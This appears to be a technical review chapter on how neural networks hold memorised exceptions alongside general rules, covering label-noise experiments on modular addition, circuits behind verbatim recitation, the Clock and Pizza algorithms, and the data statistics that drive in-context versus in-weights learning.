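In the grokking experiments, every training answer followed the rule, so a generalising circuit could eventually produce all of them. Many real tasks mix a rule with exceptions. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but "go" becomes "went". A network can fit data like these only if it also stores the exceptions, and on the efficiency account, keeping both often takes the smallest sum of squared weights. In the invented example from the previous section, storing answers took a sum equal to the number of examples, and the general circuit took 1,000. If 150 of 3,000 training examples break the rule, storing everything takes 3,000, while the rule plus the exceptions takes about 1,150. The second total would actually be somewhat higher, because a stored exception also has to outweigh the rule's answer.

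Researchers study this case by replacing some of the training answers with random wrong ones, which is called label noise. A network that fits all its training data must have memorised the wrong answers, and its accuracy on held-out examples shows how well it has learned the rule. Every wrongly labelled example is a conflict input, because its training label differs from the rule's answer.

### Wrong answers in an addition table

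Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks with one hidden layer on half of the addition table modulo 113. They replaced up to 80% of the training answers with wrong ones and varied the hidden layer from 17 to 4,097 neurons. Wide networks fitted every training answer, including the wrong ones, and their accuracy on held-out pairs rose with width. With stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, a network needed more neurons to memorise all the wrong answers. Networks below that size often gave the correct sum even for training pairs with a wrong label.

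Networks trained with many wrong answers did badly on held-out pairs, as if they had never learned the rule. To check whether they had, Liu and Lu used the fact that networks solve modular addition with waves (the clocks of the previous section). Each hidden neuron has one list of weights for the first number, one for the second and one for the possible answers, and each list is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's answer weights and the same frequency in its two input lists. The filtered network answered held-out pairs almost perfectly, even after training with 80% wrong answers. A network made from only the discarded frequencies mainly reproduced the wrong answers.

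The filter relies on knowing what the solution looks like, but it doesn't supply the whole rule, because it leaves the starting point (phase) of each wave as training set it. For the waves to add up to the right answer, the phases of a neuron's two input waves must sum to the phase of its answer wave. This held approximately in the trained networks, though less closely with more noise, so training must have produced at least that part of the solution.

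A similar filter worked less completely on a transformer. Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the matrix that produces the logits. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, and the share of wrong training answers that the model reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%.

They also tried to split the one-hidden-layer networks by whole neurons, which requires no knowledge of the solution. The procedure had three steps:

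1. Score each neuron by the largest contribution it could make to a logit, and rank the neurons by score.
2. Add neurons from the top of the ranking, one at a time, and keep the number that gives the highest accuracy on a separate set of correctly labelled pairs. These form the generalising subset.
3. Add neurons from the bottom of the ranking until they reproduce a chosen share of the wrong training answers on their own. These form the memorising subset.

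In sufficiently wide networks, the two subsets shared no neurons. The memorising subset was accurate on the wrong answers by construction. The generalising subset was more accurate on held-out pairs than the full network, especially at low noise, but filtering the full network improved accuracy much more. Even after filtering, the generalising subset was less accurate than the filtered full network, so neurons outside it must also carry part of the rule. The split therefore found two partly specialised groups of neurons rather than two self-contained mechanisms.

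### Stored answers that use the general mechanism

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied the same question in deeper networks with less noise. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers and an eight-layer one on two-step questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" In the main experiments, 5% of the training answers were wrong. Every digit of a wrong sum differed from the correct digit, so partly correct addition could not produce it. Both models learned to reproduce almost all of the wrong training answers and still answered held-out questions almost perfectly.

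The addition model learned the rule first. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the wrongly labelled sums, although the correct answers to those sums were never in its training data. It began to memorise the wrong labels only after about step 5,000.

For wrongly labelled sums, the fully trained model still computed the correct digit before outputting the memorised wrong one. Du and colleagues read out the model's provisional answer after each layer by applying the final matrix early, a method called the *logit lens*. One layer before the end, the provisional answer was the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. After the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. A larger network with the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture, trained from scratch on the addition task, showed the same pattern.

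A network may compute a result without using it, so Du and colleagues also tested whether the memorised answers depended on the general mechanism. To find Adam's mentor's crush by the rule, a model must first identify the mentor, a step it could skip if it had memorised the answer to the whole question. The researchers removed from the model's internal vectors all the information about the mentor that a linear readout could detect. This substantially lowered the probability of the memorised wrong answers, though less than it lowered the probability of correct answers to held-out questions. Disabling the attention heads that carry out the two steps had a similarly uneven effect. The model therefore seems to use the intermediate result as one of several cues for a memorised answer, so removing that result weakens recall without preventing it.

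The circuit extracted for held-out questions was often largely contained in the circuit for memorised answers. This would be weak evidence on its own, because extracted circuits can vary a lot without any difference in function, but it is consistent with the intervention results.

Du and colleagues traced the memorising in the addition model to small changes in MLP neurons. One neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, and it kept this pattern after memorising except at certain points. For 3536 + 4028, which equals 7564 but was labelled 6108 in training, its activation dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. They then replaced the trained model's MLP activations with those from a checkpoint saved before memorising began. Recall of the wrong answers fell sharply, and accuracy on held-out sums returned to 100%. Such local changes also help explain why 2,000 wrong answers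 did so little damage to the rule.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Liu and Lu found separate subsets of neurons, while Du and colleagues found overlapping circuits. These results are compatible, because the circuits connect whole attention heads and whole MLPs, and a single MLP can contain both neurons that memorise and neurons that apply the rule. The networks also differ in depth. In a network with four or eight layers, a later layer can alter the result of the rule, which is impossible with one hidden layer because every neuron adds directly to the logits. Neither study applied the other's test to its own networks, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

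Both studies found that the general rule remains in a network that gives a wrong answer, and that changing the right part of the computation makes the correct answer more likely. Both also found that the memorised answers are spread over many components.

The two studies found different orders of learning. In modular addition, the networks began to fit the wrong answers slightly before the correct training answers. Liu and Lu attribute this to computing every update from the whole training set, which can give each example in the smaller, wrongly labelled group more influence on the update. They expect the effect to weaken when each update uses a small batch of examples. Du and colleagues trained in batches and used a task whose first digit is easy to estimate, so either difference could explain why their model learned the rule first.

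Liu and Lu also report that a network classifying handwritten digits matches a larger share of the wrong labels than of the correct ones early in training, but their figures are weak evidence that it learns the wrong labels faster. With 5% label noise, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after one pass through the data. A network that misclassifies 97% of the images should match about 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance if those labels are spread evenly over the nine other digits.

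### When can a network learn the rule and store the facts?

Trained networks show that memorised answers and a general rule can coexist, but not how much capacity this takes or what the trade-offs are. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) answers these questions for a case simple enough to solve mathematically.

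Their data are random points in a space with many dimensions, each labelled +1 or −1. A hidden direction defines the rule: points on one side are +1 and points on the other are −1. A fraction 1 − ε of the training points follows this rule. The remaining fraction ε, the "facts", get their labels by coin toss, and the learner does not know which points these are. Training on these data is the same as training on noisy labels, but the measure of success is different, because the learner must also reproduce the facts. Farné and colleagues calculate two errors in the limit of many points and many dimensions:

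- The generalisation error is the share of new points that the learner labels against the rule.
- The memorisation error is the share of facts in the training data that it gets wrong.

A linear learner can only choose a direction, so it cannot keep both errors low. If it found the hidden direction exactly, it would get half of the facts wrong.

The researchers then study kernel methods, which label a new point by its similarity to the training points and behave like very wide networks whose hidden features stay fixed. The similarity K(ρ) depends on the angle between two points, through its cosine ρ. In a space with many dimensions, two different random points are almost perpendicular, so ρ is close to 0, while a point compared with itself has ρ = 1. Only two properties of K then matter:

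a = K′(0)

b = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The number a measures how strongly the learner responds to a point's direction, which it needs for the rule. The number b measures the extra similarity that a point has only with itself. The learner can use b to memorise the label of one training point while hardly affecting its answers on new ones.

Training with squared error also includes a penalty of strength λ, which plays the role of weight decay. The lowest generalisation error comes from

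λ = a × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − b

or from a vanishingly small λ if the right-hand side is negative. The store b takes the place of part of the penalty. A penalty stops the learner from bending the rule to fit the facts, but it does so by leaving some of the facts unlearned. A private store protects the rule by giving the facts somewhere else to go.

If b is just large enough to make λ zero, the learner stores every fact and learns the rule as well as any learner of this kind can. For this, b must be 0.94 times a with 10% facts and 1.45 times a with 20% facts. If b is smaller, the learner can still reach the lowest generalisation error, but only with a penalty that makes it lose some facts. If b is larger, it keeps all the facts but learns the rule less well. With hinge loss, another common training objective, no setting achieves both optima exactly, though the trade-off has a similar shape.

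Test accuracy alone doesn't show how many facts a method gets right. With 10% facts and two rule-following points per dimension, the best possible method mislabels 20.1% of new points. A linear learner and two kernels trained with squared error all reached 20.8% error at their best λ, but they got different numbers of facts right at that setting.

These learners cannot change their features, whereas ordinary networks can. To test the effect of learning features, Farné and colleagues trained image networks on 6,144 photographs. Cats were labelled +1, dogs −1, and 1,228 cars had random labels. After training, they froze each network's features and refitted only the last layer with different penalties. With random features, the penalty that worked best on new cats and dogs got a substantial share of the car labels wrong. Features learned by a two-layer network reduced these errors, and with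 features from a four-layer network, the best penalty for cats and dogs still got every car label right. The experiment does not show that depth itself caused the improvement. It is also easier than the theoretical case in one respect, because cars look nothing like cats or dogs, so the image is enough to identify which inputs are facts.

### What makes a language model recite?

In these experiments, the network gives a stored answer when it receives an exact training input. A language model's input is a stretch of text, which the model may continue with a memorised passage or a new sentence. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for the connections that determine which of these the model produces, using GPT-Neo-125m, a small language model with public training data.

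From about 16 million Wikipedia passages in those data, they selected the 4,047 for which the model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. They then shortened each opening until the model no longer followed the original. At that point, a single token could determine whether the model recited the passage. After a phrase like "Marek is a Polish weightlifter", the model continued with the memorised text if the next token was a full stop, but with different text if it was "who".

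The researchers used these turning points to study the decision to recite separately from the continuation. For the decision, they compared an opening at a turning point with a similar, non-memorised opening after which the model would predict the same token that continued the memorised text. For the continuation, they compared the turning-point opening followed by the memorised token with the same opening followed by the model's preferred token. In each case, they searched for the smallest set of connections that accounted for at least 85% of the difference in the model's output.

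The decision circuit had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the model, and the continuation circuit had 14, or 0.04%. These sizes depend heavily on how they are measured. When the researchers measured the decision task in the opposite direction, by restoring the model's normal choice, they found circuits with 1,923 and 5,614 connections, up to 17% of the model.

The smaller decision circuit also controlled the continuation. Patching it with values from the diverging text reduced how often the model stayed on the memorised text from 97% to 13%, the same result as replacing the values throughout the model. The 14-connection circuit transferred less well to the decision task, where it accounted for 41% of the effect. Starting to recite therefore seems to involve something that continuing does not.

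Lasy and colleagues then tested both circuits on the continuation task with memorised text from other sources. They tried to block recitation by inserting values from the diverging text, and to induce it by doing the reverse. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was the memorised token.

| Text | Memorised text, no change | Blocked with continuation circuit | Blocked with decision circuit | Diverging text, no change | Induced with continuation circuit | Induced with decision circuit |
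|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 77.6% | 10.2% | 9.3% | 9.9% | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| Enron emails | 86.4% | 20.5% | 3.3% | 19.6% | 22.8% | 51.5% |
| Common Crawl web pages | 90.5% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 23.8% | 47.4% |

Blocking recitation transferred to all three sources, while inducing it worked only in part. This may be because different kinds of text trigger recitation in different ways, or because blocking is easier, since any sufficiently damaging change will stop a recitation. On Common Crawl, after blocking with the continuation circuit, the memorised token still ranked first in 4.5% of cases and the expected alternative did in 18%. In the remaining 78%, some other token ranked first, which suggests that the change did more than switch the model from one path to the other.

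The circuits also depended on the matched prompts. When the researchers used zeros or averages instead of values from the paired text, the continuation circuit's token accuracies fell to 0.15% or less. The examples they print are mostly formulaic biographies of athletes, so some of what counts as recitation may come from a general template for such articles. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger starts the recitation of text stored throughout the model. Their results are consistent with this, but they tested only one small model and did not locate the stored text.

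### Two paths for one sum

Some mechanisms run side by side without competing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time, adds two-digit numbers. It uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out the last digit exactly. The second path resembles a memorised table of single-digit sums. For example, one of its features (a recognisable pattern of activity inside the model) is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours answers that end in 5.

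*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) includes a guide for scoring diagrams of a model's computation, which lists these paths as an example of "parallel / competing computation". That category covers both rival candidate answers and independent paths that combine into one answer, but these work differently. As a simplified example with invented values, suppose a model is computing 46 + 29 and the possible answers run from 0 to 99. The rough path adds 5 to the logit of every number from 70 to 79, and the last-digit path adds 5 to the logit of every number ending in 5.

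| Paths active | Logit of 75 | Other answers with a logit of 5 | Probability of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 18 | 89% |
| Rough size only | 5 | 9 | 9% |
| Last digit only | 5 | 9 | 9% |

Each path alone leaves ten candidates tied for the sum, and only 75 is on both lists, so both paths are needed to identify it. A memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, by contrast, can each supply a complete answer, so one can replace the other.

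Weight decay can shift a network from one complete circuit to a more efficient one, but the rough path can't replace the last-digit path. If the model lost its last-digit path, doubling the strength of the rough path would raise the scores of all ten answers from 70 to 79 equally and leave them tied. Training on sums therefore favours keeping both paths.

The network also doesn't switch to one path when the other is wrong. If the rough path placed the sum in the eighties, 85 would have the highest logit, combining the wrong size with the correct last digit.

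## When several general solutions would work, what picks one?

A test set can expose memorising, but it can't distinguish between general solutions that always give the right answer. For example, two correct ways of adding modulo 59 agree on every pair of numbers. To tell them apart, researchers compare the sizes of the logits or study the computation inside the network.

### The Clock and the Pizza

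*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, every attention head always gave both numbers equal weight. Both placed the numbers on circles, like the addition network that Nanda and colleagues had analyzed, but the two networks seemed to combine the numbers in different ways.

The network with ordinary attention appeared to use the *Clock*, Zhong and colleagues' name for the method known from that earlier work. It adds the two angles, which requires multiplying their sines and cosines. Attention can multiply because each head multiplies the vector it copies from a position by the weight it gives that position. The second network's constant attention weights rule this out, and it used a method the researchers call the *Pizza*.

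The Pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and so do 6 and 10. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8. Since 2 and 8 are opposite each other, both midpoints fall on one line through the centre. Every possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The areas nearest to each line look like slices of a pizza. The token codes are the same as in the Clock, with w = 2πk/59 for a circle of speed k. The remaining steps are:

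1. The network averages the two points, which gives cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
2. The MLP takes absolute values of combinations of these coordinates and subtracts them. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, this turns the half-angle w(a+b)/2 into the full angle w(a+b).
3. The last matrix compares the result with every possible answer c, whose logit is about |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

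An MLP whose neurons pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones can easily compute absolute values, since two such neurons are enough for each.

The Clock's logit is the same formula without the first factor. That factor makes the Pizza unreliable for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint between 5 and 11 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 1 and 7, although the two sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles. Its three main ones had k = 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the first factor is 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34 on these circles, so the second and third can supply the answer when the first can't.

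Zhong and colleagues measured these differences in two ways. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a logit responds to small changes in the codes of the two numbers. The Pizza averages the codes, which treats both numbers alike, so it should score close to 100%. *Distance irrelevance* is close to 0 if the logit of the right answer depends mainly on the difference between the numbers, as the Pizza's formula predicts. The network with constant attention scored 99.4% and 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention scored 33.4% and 0.85.

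An intervention led to the same conclusion. When the researchers left only one circle in the token codes of the constant-attention network, its accuracy dropped to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between the numbers. The Pizza formula then accounted for 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference under the same treatment.

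### How architecture shifts the balance

Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with different mixes of learned and constant attention. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza and those with mostly learned attention the Clock, with a fairly clear boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to learn the Clock. The researchers suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, because an attention weight is a single number at any width. At a width of 1,024, eight times their usual size, they found a network that used the Pizza even with fully learned attention, though only after several tries.

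This boundary applies to a minority of the networks. Among transformers with perfect validation accuracy, 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged their number codes in circles. Zhong and colleagues left the other solutions largely unexplained.

### One algorithm or two?

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the two networks differ in the way Zhong and colleagues described. Moisescu-Pareja's team grouped the MLP's neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to each group together. If attention had already added the angles, as the Clock requires, these inputs would lie on a circle. In networks with ordinary attention, they filled a disc, the shape that averaging produces. The same was true of a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Across hundreds of trained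 networks, ordinary and constant attention gave nearly the same distribution of neurons. Only a network that received the two number codes side by side, without adding them, kept both angles separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice.

This is good evidence that attention does not finish the addition before the MLP begins. The disc also appeared in the released Clock network, so width does not explain it. However, the shape of the MLP's input does not show how the rest of the network uses it. The two original networks may start from the same disc and use it differently, since they differed in their logits and in how they failed with a single circle.

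Whether these solutions share an algorithm also depends on how abstractly we describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares them all to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency approximately narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer fits all the groups well. At this level of abstraction, Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm.

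The abstract description predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and measurements matched this for both kinds of transformer and for networks without attention. But a network with one hidden layer and fixed input codes learns every possible frequency (about half as many as the modulus), while one with an extra layer or trainable codes learns only a few. McCracken and colleagues do not know why architecture makes this difference.

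### How the learning rule changes the circuit

Networks can use the same algorithm but spread it over very different numbers of neurons, so Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, distinguish the algorithm from the circuit that implements it. They varied the learning rule, which consists of the method for computing each weight's training signal and the optimiser that turns those signals into weight changes. Their main network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned addition modulo 31. Every learning rule that led to grokking produced the same kind of wave-based computation.

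To measure the size of the circuit, they took the norm of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated

effective number of neurons = (sum of norms)² / (sum of squared norms)

Four neurons with equal norms have an effective count of 4, while four with norms of 3, 1, 0 and 0 have an effective count of 1.6. With Adam, a standard optimiser, the first hidden layer had an effective count of about 154, and about 84 of its neurons were almost unused.

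Sager and colleagues attribute this concentration to uneven *credit*, the size of the training signal that reaches a neuron's incoming weights. Weight decay pulls every neuron towards zero, so a neuron with little credit shrinks. When they rescaled the signals to give every neuron equal credit, keeping each signal's direction, the effective count rose to 254. Training loss stayed about the same, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

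Two further experiments isolated the cause. The first left the signals alone and scaled each neuron's weight decay to match its credit, and the circuit spread just as widely. The second equalised the signals but kept each neuron's ratio of credit to decay, and the circuit stayed concentrated. At least in this network, then, how widely the circuit spreads depends on each neuron's credit relative to its decay.

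Optimisers differ in which weights they rescale together. LARS, RMSProp, LAMB, Adafactor, Lion, Muon and Shampoo gave concentrated circuits, with effective counts of about 120 to 157 neurons. Nero, which rescales each neuron's signal separately, gave about 252. This comparison is weaker evidence than the interventions, because Nero ran without weight decay and the other seven ran with it. But in a controlled test, the circuit stayed as concentrated as before when groups of eight or more neurons shared one scaling factor, and it spread fully only when every neuron had its own. Deep feedback control, which replaces the usual training signal with one from a controller that steers the output towards its target, also gave a distributed circuit, with about 235 neurons.

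The random seed, which sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training, made little difference to circuit size. In five runs with Adam, the effective count was between 59% and 67% of the layer when test accuracy reached 95%, and it changed by at most five percentage points afterwards. Nearly the whole layer was in use when the network first fitted its training data, so the circuit became concentrated during the grokking delay. Even after grokking, switching a network to equal credit raised the effective count from 60% to over 95% of the layer within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 98%.

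The size of a circuit affects later learning and resistance to damage, which accuracy on addition doesn't measure. After learning addition, the concentrated network needed 640 epochs to learn subtraction, while the distributed one needed 1,540, slightly more than a new network needed. Much of the concentrated network's advantage came from neurons it hadn't used for addition. The distributed network withstood more damage. When the researchers repeatedly removed the neuron whose loss hurt accuracy most, it took 61 removals to bring the distributed network's accuracy below 50%, compared with 23 for the concentrated one.

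### Three places for one induction head

Initial weights can matter much more when a network has several places to build the same mechanism. An induction head relies on an earlier head's record of the previous token. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, trained a transformer with three layers, one head per layer and no MLPs to continue pairs of tokens that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Any two of the layers can hold these two heads, so three circuits are possible.

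The researchers varied the starting values of two weights and recorded which circuit the network ended up with. The 1–2 weight sets how strongly layer 2 matches the current token against the records from layer 1. The 2–3 weight does the same for layer 3 and the records from layer 2.

| Circuit | Records the previous token | Matches and copies | Starting values that favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
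| 1–2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Large 1–2 weight and large 2–3 weight |
| 1–3 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Larger 1–2 weight |
| 2–3 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Large 2–3 weight |

The simplest prediction, that the circuit whose own weights start largest will win, works for the 2–3 circuit but fails for the other two. The 1–3 circuit benefits from the 1–2 weight, which it doesn't use, and the 1–2 circuit needs a large 2–3 weight as well as its own.

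Musat and colleagues suggest that this happens because the circuits affect one another during training. The 1–2 and 1–3 circuits both need layer 1 to record the previous token, so progress on one helps the other. The 2–3 circuit needs layers 2 and 3 for different jobs, so it competes with both of them. A large 2–3 weight may therefore help the 1–2 circuit indirectly, by strengthening the 2–3 circuit, which holds back the 1–3 circuit. The boundaries between outcomes fit this account because they were sharp between the 2–3 circuit and either of the others, but gradual between the 1–2 and 1–3 circuits. Training curves from 12 random seeds also appear to support the account, but it remains an interpretation of one very small model.

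### Sentence structure or word order

Training data can also favour one rule over another when both fit every training example. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained six-layer transformers to turn artificial English statements into questions. A network can do this by bringing to the front either the first auxiliary verb (a word-order rule) or the main clause's auxiliary (a structure rule, which is correct in English). All the training questions fitted both rules. The sentence "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is a conflict input, because the word-order rule moves "doesn't" and the structure rule moves "does".

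The networks also learned to copy statements, some of which had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the unicorn sentence. Qin and colleagues varied the share of statements with such a clause and trained 50 networks, each with a different random seed, on each set of data. All the networks answered ordinary test questions perfectly. On conflict questions, networks strongly favoured the structure rule if every statement they had copied contained such a clause, but none learned it if they had never seen one. The researchers argue that a clause of varying length makes nearby words a poor guide to the verb, which makes it worthwhile to track the sentence's structure.

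Mixed data made the result much less predictable. When only 1% of the copied statements lacked an inserted clause, networks were far less likely to learn the structure rule. At 10%, runs that stabilized ended near either 100% or 0% accuracy on conflict questions, depending on the seed. Other runs swung between high and low accuracy on these questions during training, although their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed stable. At 99%, the networks consistently followed the word-order rule.

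The networks also needed varied training sentences to commit to either rule. When all the copied statements had an inserted clause but used fewer than five sentence structures, the networks applied the structure rule only to sentences like those they had seen. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably adopted the structure rule. The random seed therefore had a large effect on the choice of rule when the data gave mixed or limited support, but it barely affected circuit size in the addition experiments. Qin and colleagues inferred the rules from the networks' answers, so the results do not show whether unstable runs kept both mechanisms or repeatedly rebuilt one.

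## What training data make a transformer answer from its context rather than its weights?

The two rules for forming questions competed inside the network's weights. A transformer can also find an answer in its prompt, and this in-context learning competes with *in-weights learning*, which is answering from associations stored in the weights during training. Large language models do both, although they are not explicitly trained to learn from prompts. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Stephanie Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked whether the statistics of text could explain this. Words come in bursts, so a rare name that appears once in an article is likely to appear again soon. A few words are very common and most are rare, and the same word can mean different things in different places. The researchers built these properties into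 a set of labelled images, mostly one at a time, trained a transformer on them and measured how it found its answers.

### The image-label task

The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Every training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training.

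In a *bursty* sequence, the query's character appeared three times among the eight labelled images. A second character also appeared three times, so the network could not succeed by giving the most common label. In the remaining sequences, the researchers drew the characters at random, and the context rarely helped. A network could answer a bursty sequence from its context or from its weights, but usually needed its weights for the others. The two strategies compete because the labels are fixed. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that reassigns the labels in every sequence, which leaves the context as the only source of the answer.

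Two kinds of test sequence separated the strategies:

- In the context test, the eight images showed two characters that the network had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. The researchers compared only the network's scores for 0 and 1, so guessing gave 50%.
- In the weights test, all the characters were familiar and had their usual labels, but the query's character did not appear among the eight. Guessing gave about 1 in 1,600.

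The researchers also ran the context test on familiar characters with reassigned labels, which makes each sequence a conflict input. Accuracy was only slightly higher than on new characters. A network could be accurate on this test and still give the stored label a higher score than either 0 or 1, so the result does not show that the network would always have chosen the context's label over the stored one.

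### What moved the balance

The main network was a 12-layer transformer with about 830,000 parameters. As the share of bursty sequences rose, the network did better on the context test and worse on the weights test.

Increasing the number of classes (different characters) had a similar effect. With 90% bursty sequences, going from 100 classes to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Rotating and mirroring the images gave 12,800 classes and shifted the balance further toward in-context learning. However, some characters look the same when rotated or mirrored, so the same image could have several labels. In a separate test of that effect, each class had several possible labels, and its label stayed consistent only within a sequence. This also strengthened in-context learning.

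They expected variation within a class to make the task harder for both strategies. They compared classes consisting of a single image, the same image with random pixel noise, and all 20 drawings. More variation tended to increase in-context learning, because it hampered memorising more than it hampered matching the query to the examples. This has a limit, since the network still has to recognise that two drawings show the same character. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) reports that a three-layer model with one attention head per layer did not learn from context when trained on bursty sequences alone, but did when the sequences also contained exact copies. Exact copies make matching easier, so the two findings are compatible if variation helps only while the network can still find the match.

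Architecture matters too. Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, on the same data with 1,600 classes. They searched broadly over training settings, but none of the networks performed above chance on the context test.

### Why a moderate skew allows both

In all these experiments, every class was equally common, and no network did well on both tests. The researchers then made some classes more common than others, following a Zipfian distribution, in which the class of rank x appears with a probability proportional to 1/x^α. The exponent α sets the skew. At 0, all classes are equally common, and many natural languages have an exponent of about 1. For 12,800 classes, the formula gives these shares:

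| Exponent α | Share of the 10 most common classes | Share of the other 12,790 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 29% | 71% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

With an exponent of 0, the network learned only from context. With high exponents, it memorised the common classes and lost in-context learning. At 1, it did well on both the context test and the weights test for the ten most common classes. At every exponent, it performed at chance on the weights test for the rare classes. This suggests that a moderate skew allows both strategies because the common classes recur often enough for the network to memorise them. The rare classes make up most of the data, but each appears too rarely to be memorised, so the network can reduce its error on them only by using the context.

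The network trained with an exponent of 1 could answer from either its context or its weights, but its output did not reliably follow the context. On the context test, Stephanie Chan and colleagues let it choose from all possible labels. It gave one of the two labels in the prompt less often than other networks did, and its accuracy was relatively low. When they scored only those two labels, it chose well between them.

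### A race between two ways of learning

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these effects in a much simpler network. It had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small MLP that chose the label. The items were random vectors instead of images. Each sequence contained eight items, each with one of 32 possible labels. More repetition in the context, more classes and more variation within each class all moved the network from in-weights to in-context learning, and with a Zipf exponent of 1 the network could again do both.

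Reddy proposes that the network learns the two solutions, memorising and learning from context, independently and at different speeds until the loss is close to zero. More classes or more variation slow down memorising, while more repetition speeds up learning from context. The faster solution removes most of the error, leaving little for the slower one to learn from. With an exponent of 1, the network memorises the common classes early. It then learns from context because of the rare classes, and once it can, memorising stops.

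In a further experiment, Reddy trained the network on a mix of sequences. Some had new classes with random labels, so the network could label them only from the context, while others usually required the weights. The network learned both solutions, so at least in this network, the usual trade-off does not come from a lack of capacity for both.

The race between memorising and using context may also explain why the Omniglot network with 1,600 classes memorised much more slowly than the one with 100, even after the researchers allowed for how often each class had appeared in training. If the network was already answering from context, training on each new example would have strengthened memorisation less.

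The two set-ups differed in one result. Reddy's network always ended up with in-weights learning if even a small share of the sequences had randomly drawn classes, because it cannot solve those from context and only the weights can bring the loss to zero. The 12-layer transformer showed strong in-context learning when 10% of the sequences were of this kind, though it could lose some of this ability with longer training.

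### Why the induction head forms suddenly

In Reddy's network, in-context learning came from an induction head. The first layer gives each label a record of the item before it. The second layer matches the query to these records and copies the right label, which the MLP then reads out.

Accuracy on new classes rose slowly at first and then jumped. During the slow phase, the network learned to guess one of the eight labels in the prompt, which raises accuracy from 1 in 32 (3%) to 1 in 8 (12.5%). The attention patterns for recording the previous item and for matching appeared only at the jump.

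Reddy explained the jump with a simplified formula that has three adjustable strengths: p for attention to the previous item, m for matching and c for reading out the label. For eight labelled items and 32 labels, it is

y = m × e^p / (e^p + 8)

z = c × (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 16)

z′ = c × e^y / (e^y + 16)

probability of the right label = 1 / (1 + 7e^(−z) + 24e^(−z′))

Here z is the right label's lead, in logits, over the seven other labels in the prompt, and z′ is its lead over the 24 labels that are not in the prompt. Putting some invented strengths into the formula shows how the steps depend on one another:

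| Read-out c | Matching m | Previous item p | Probability of the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 3% |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 40 | 0 | 5 | 10% |
| 40 | 4 | 0 | 27% |
| 40 | 4 | 5 | almost 100% |

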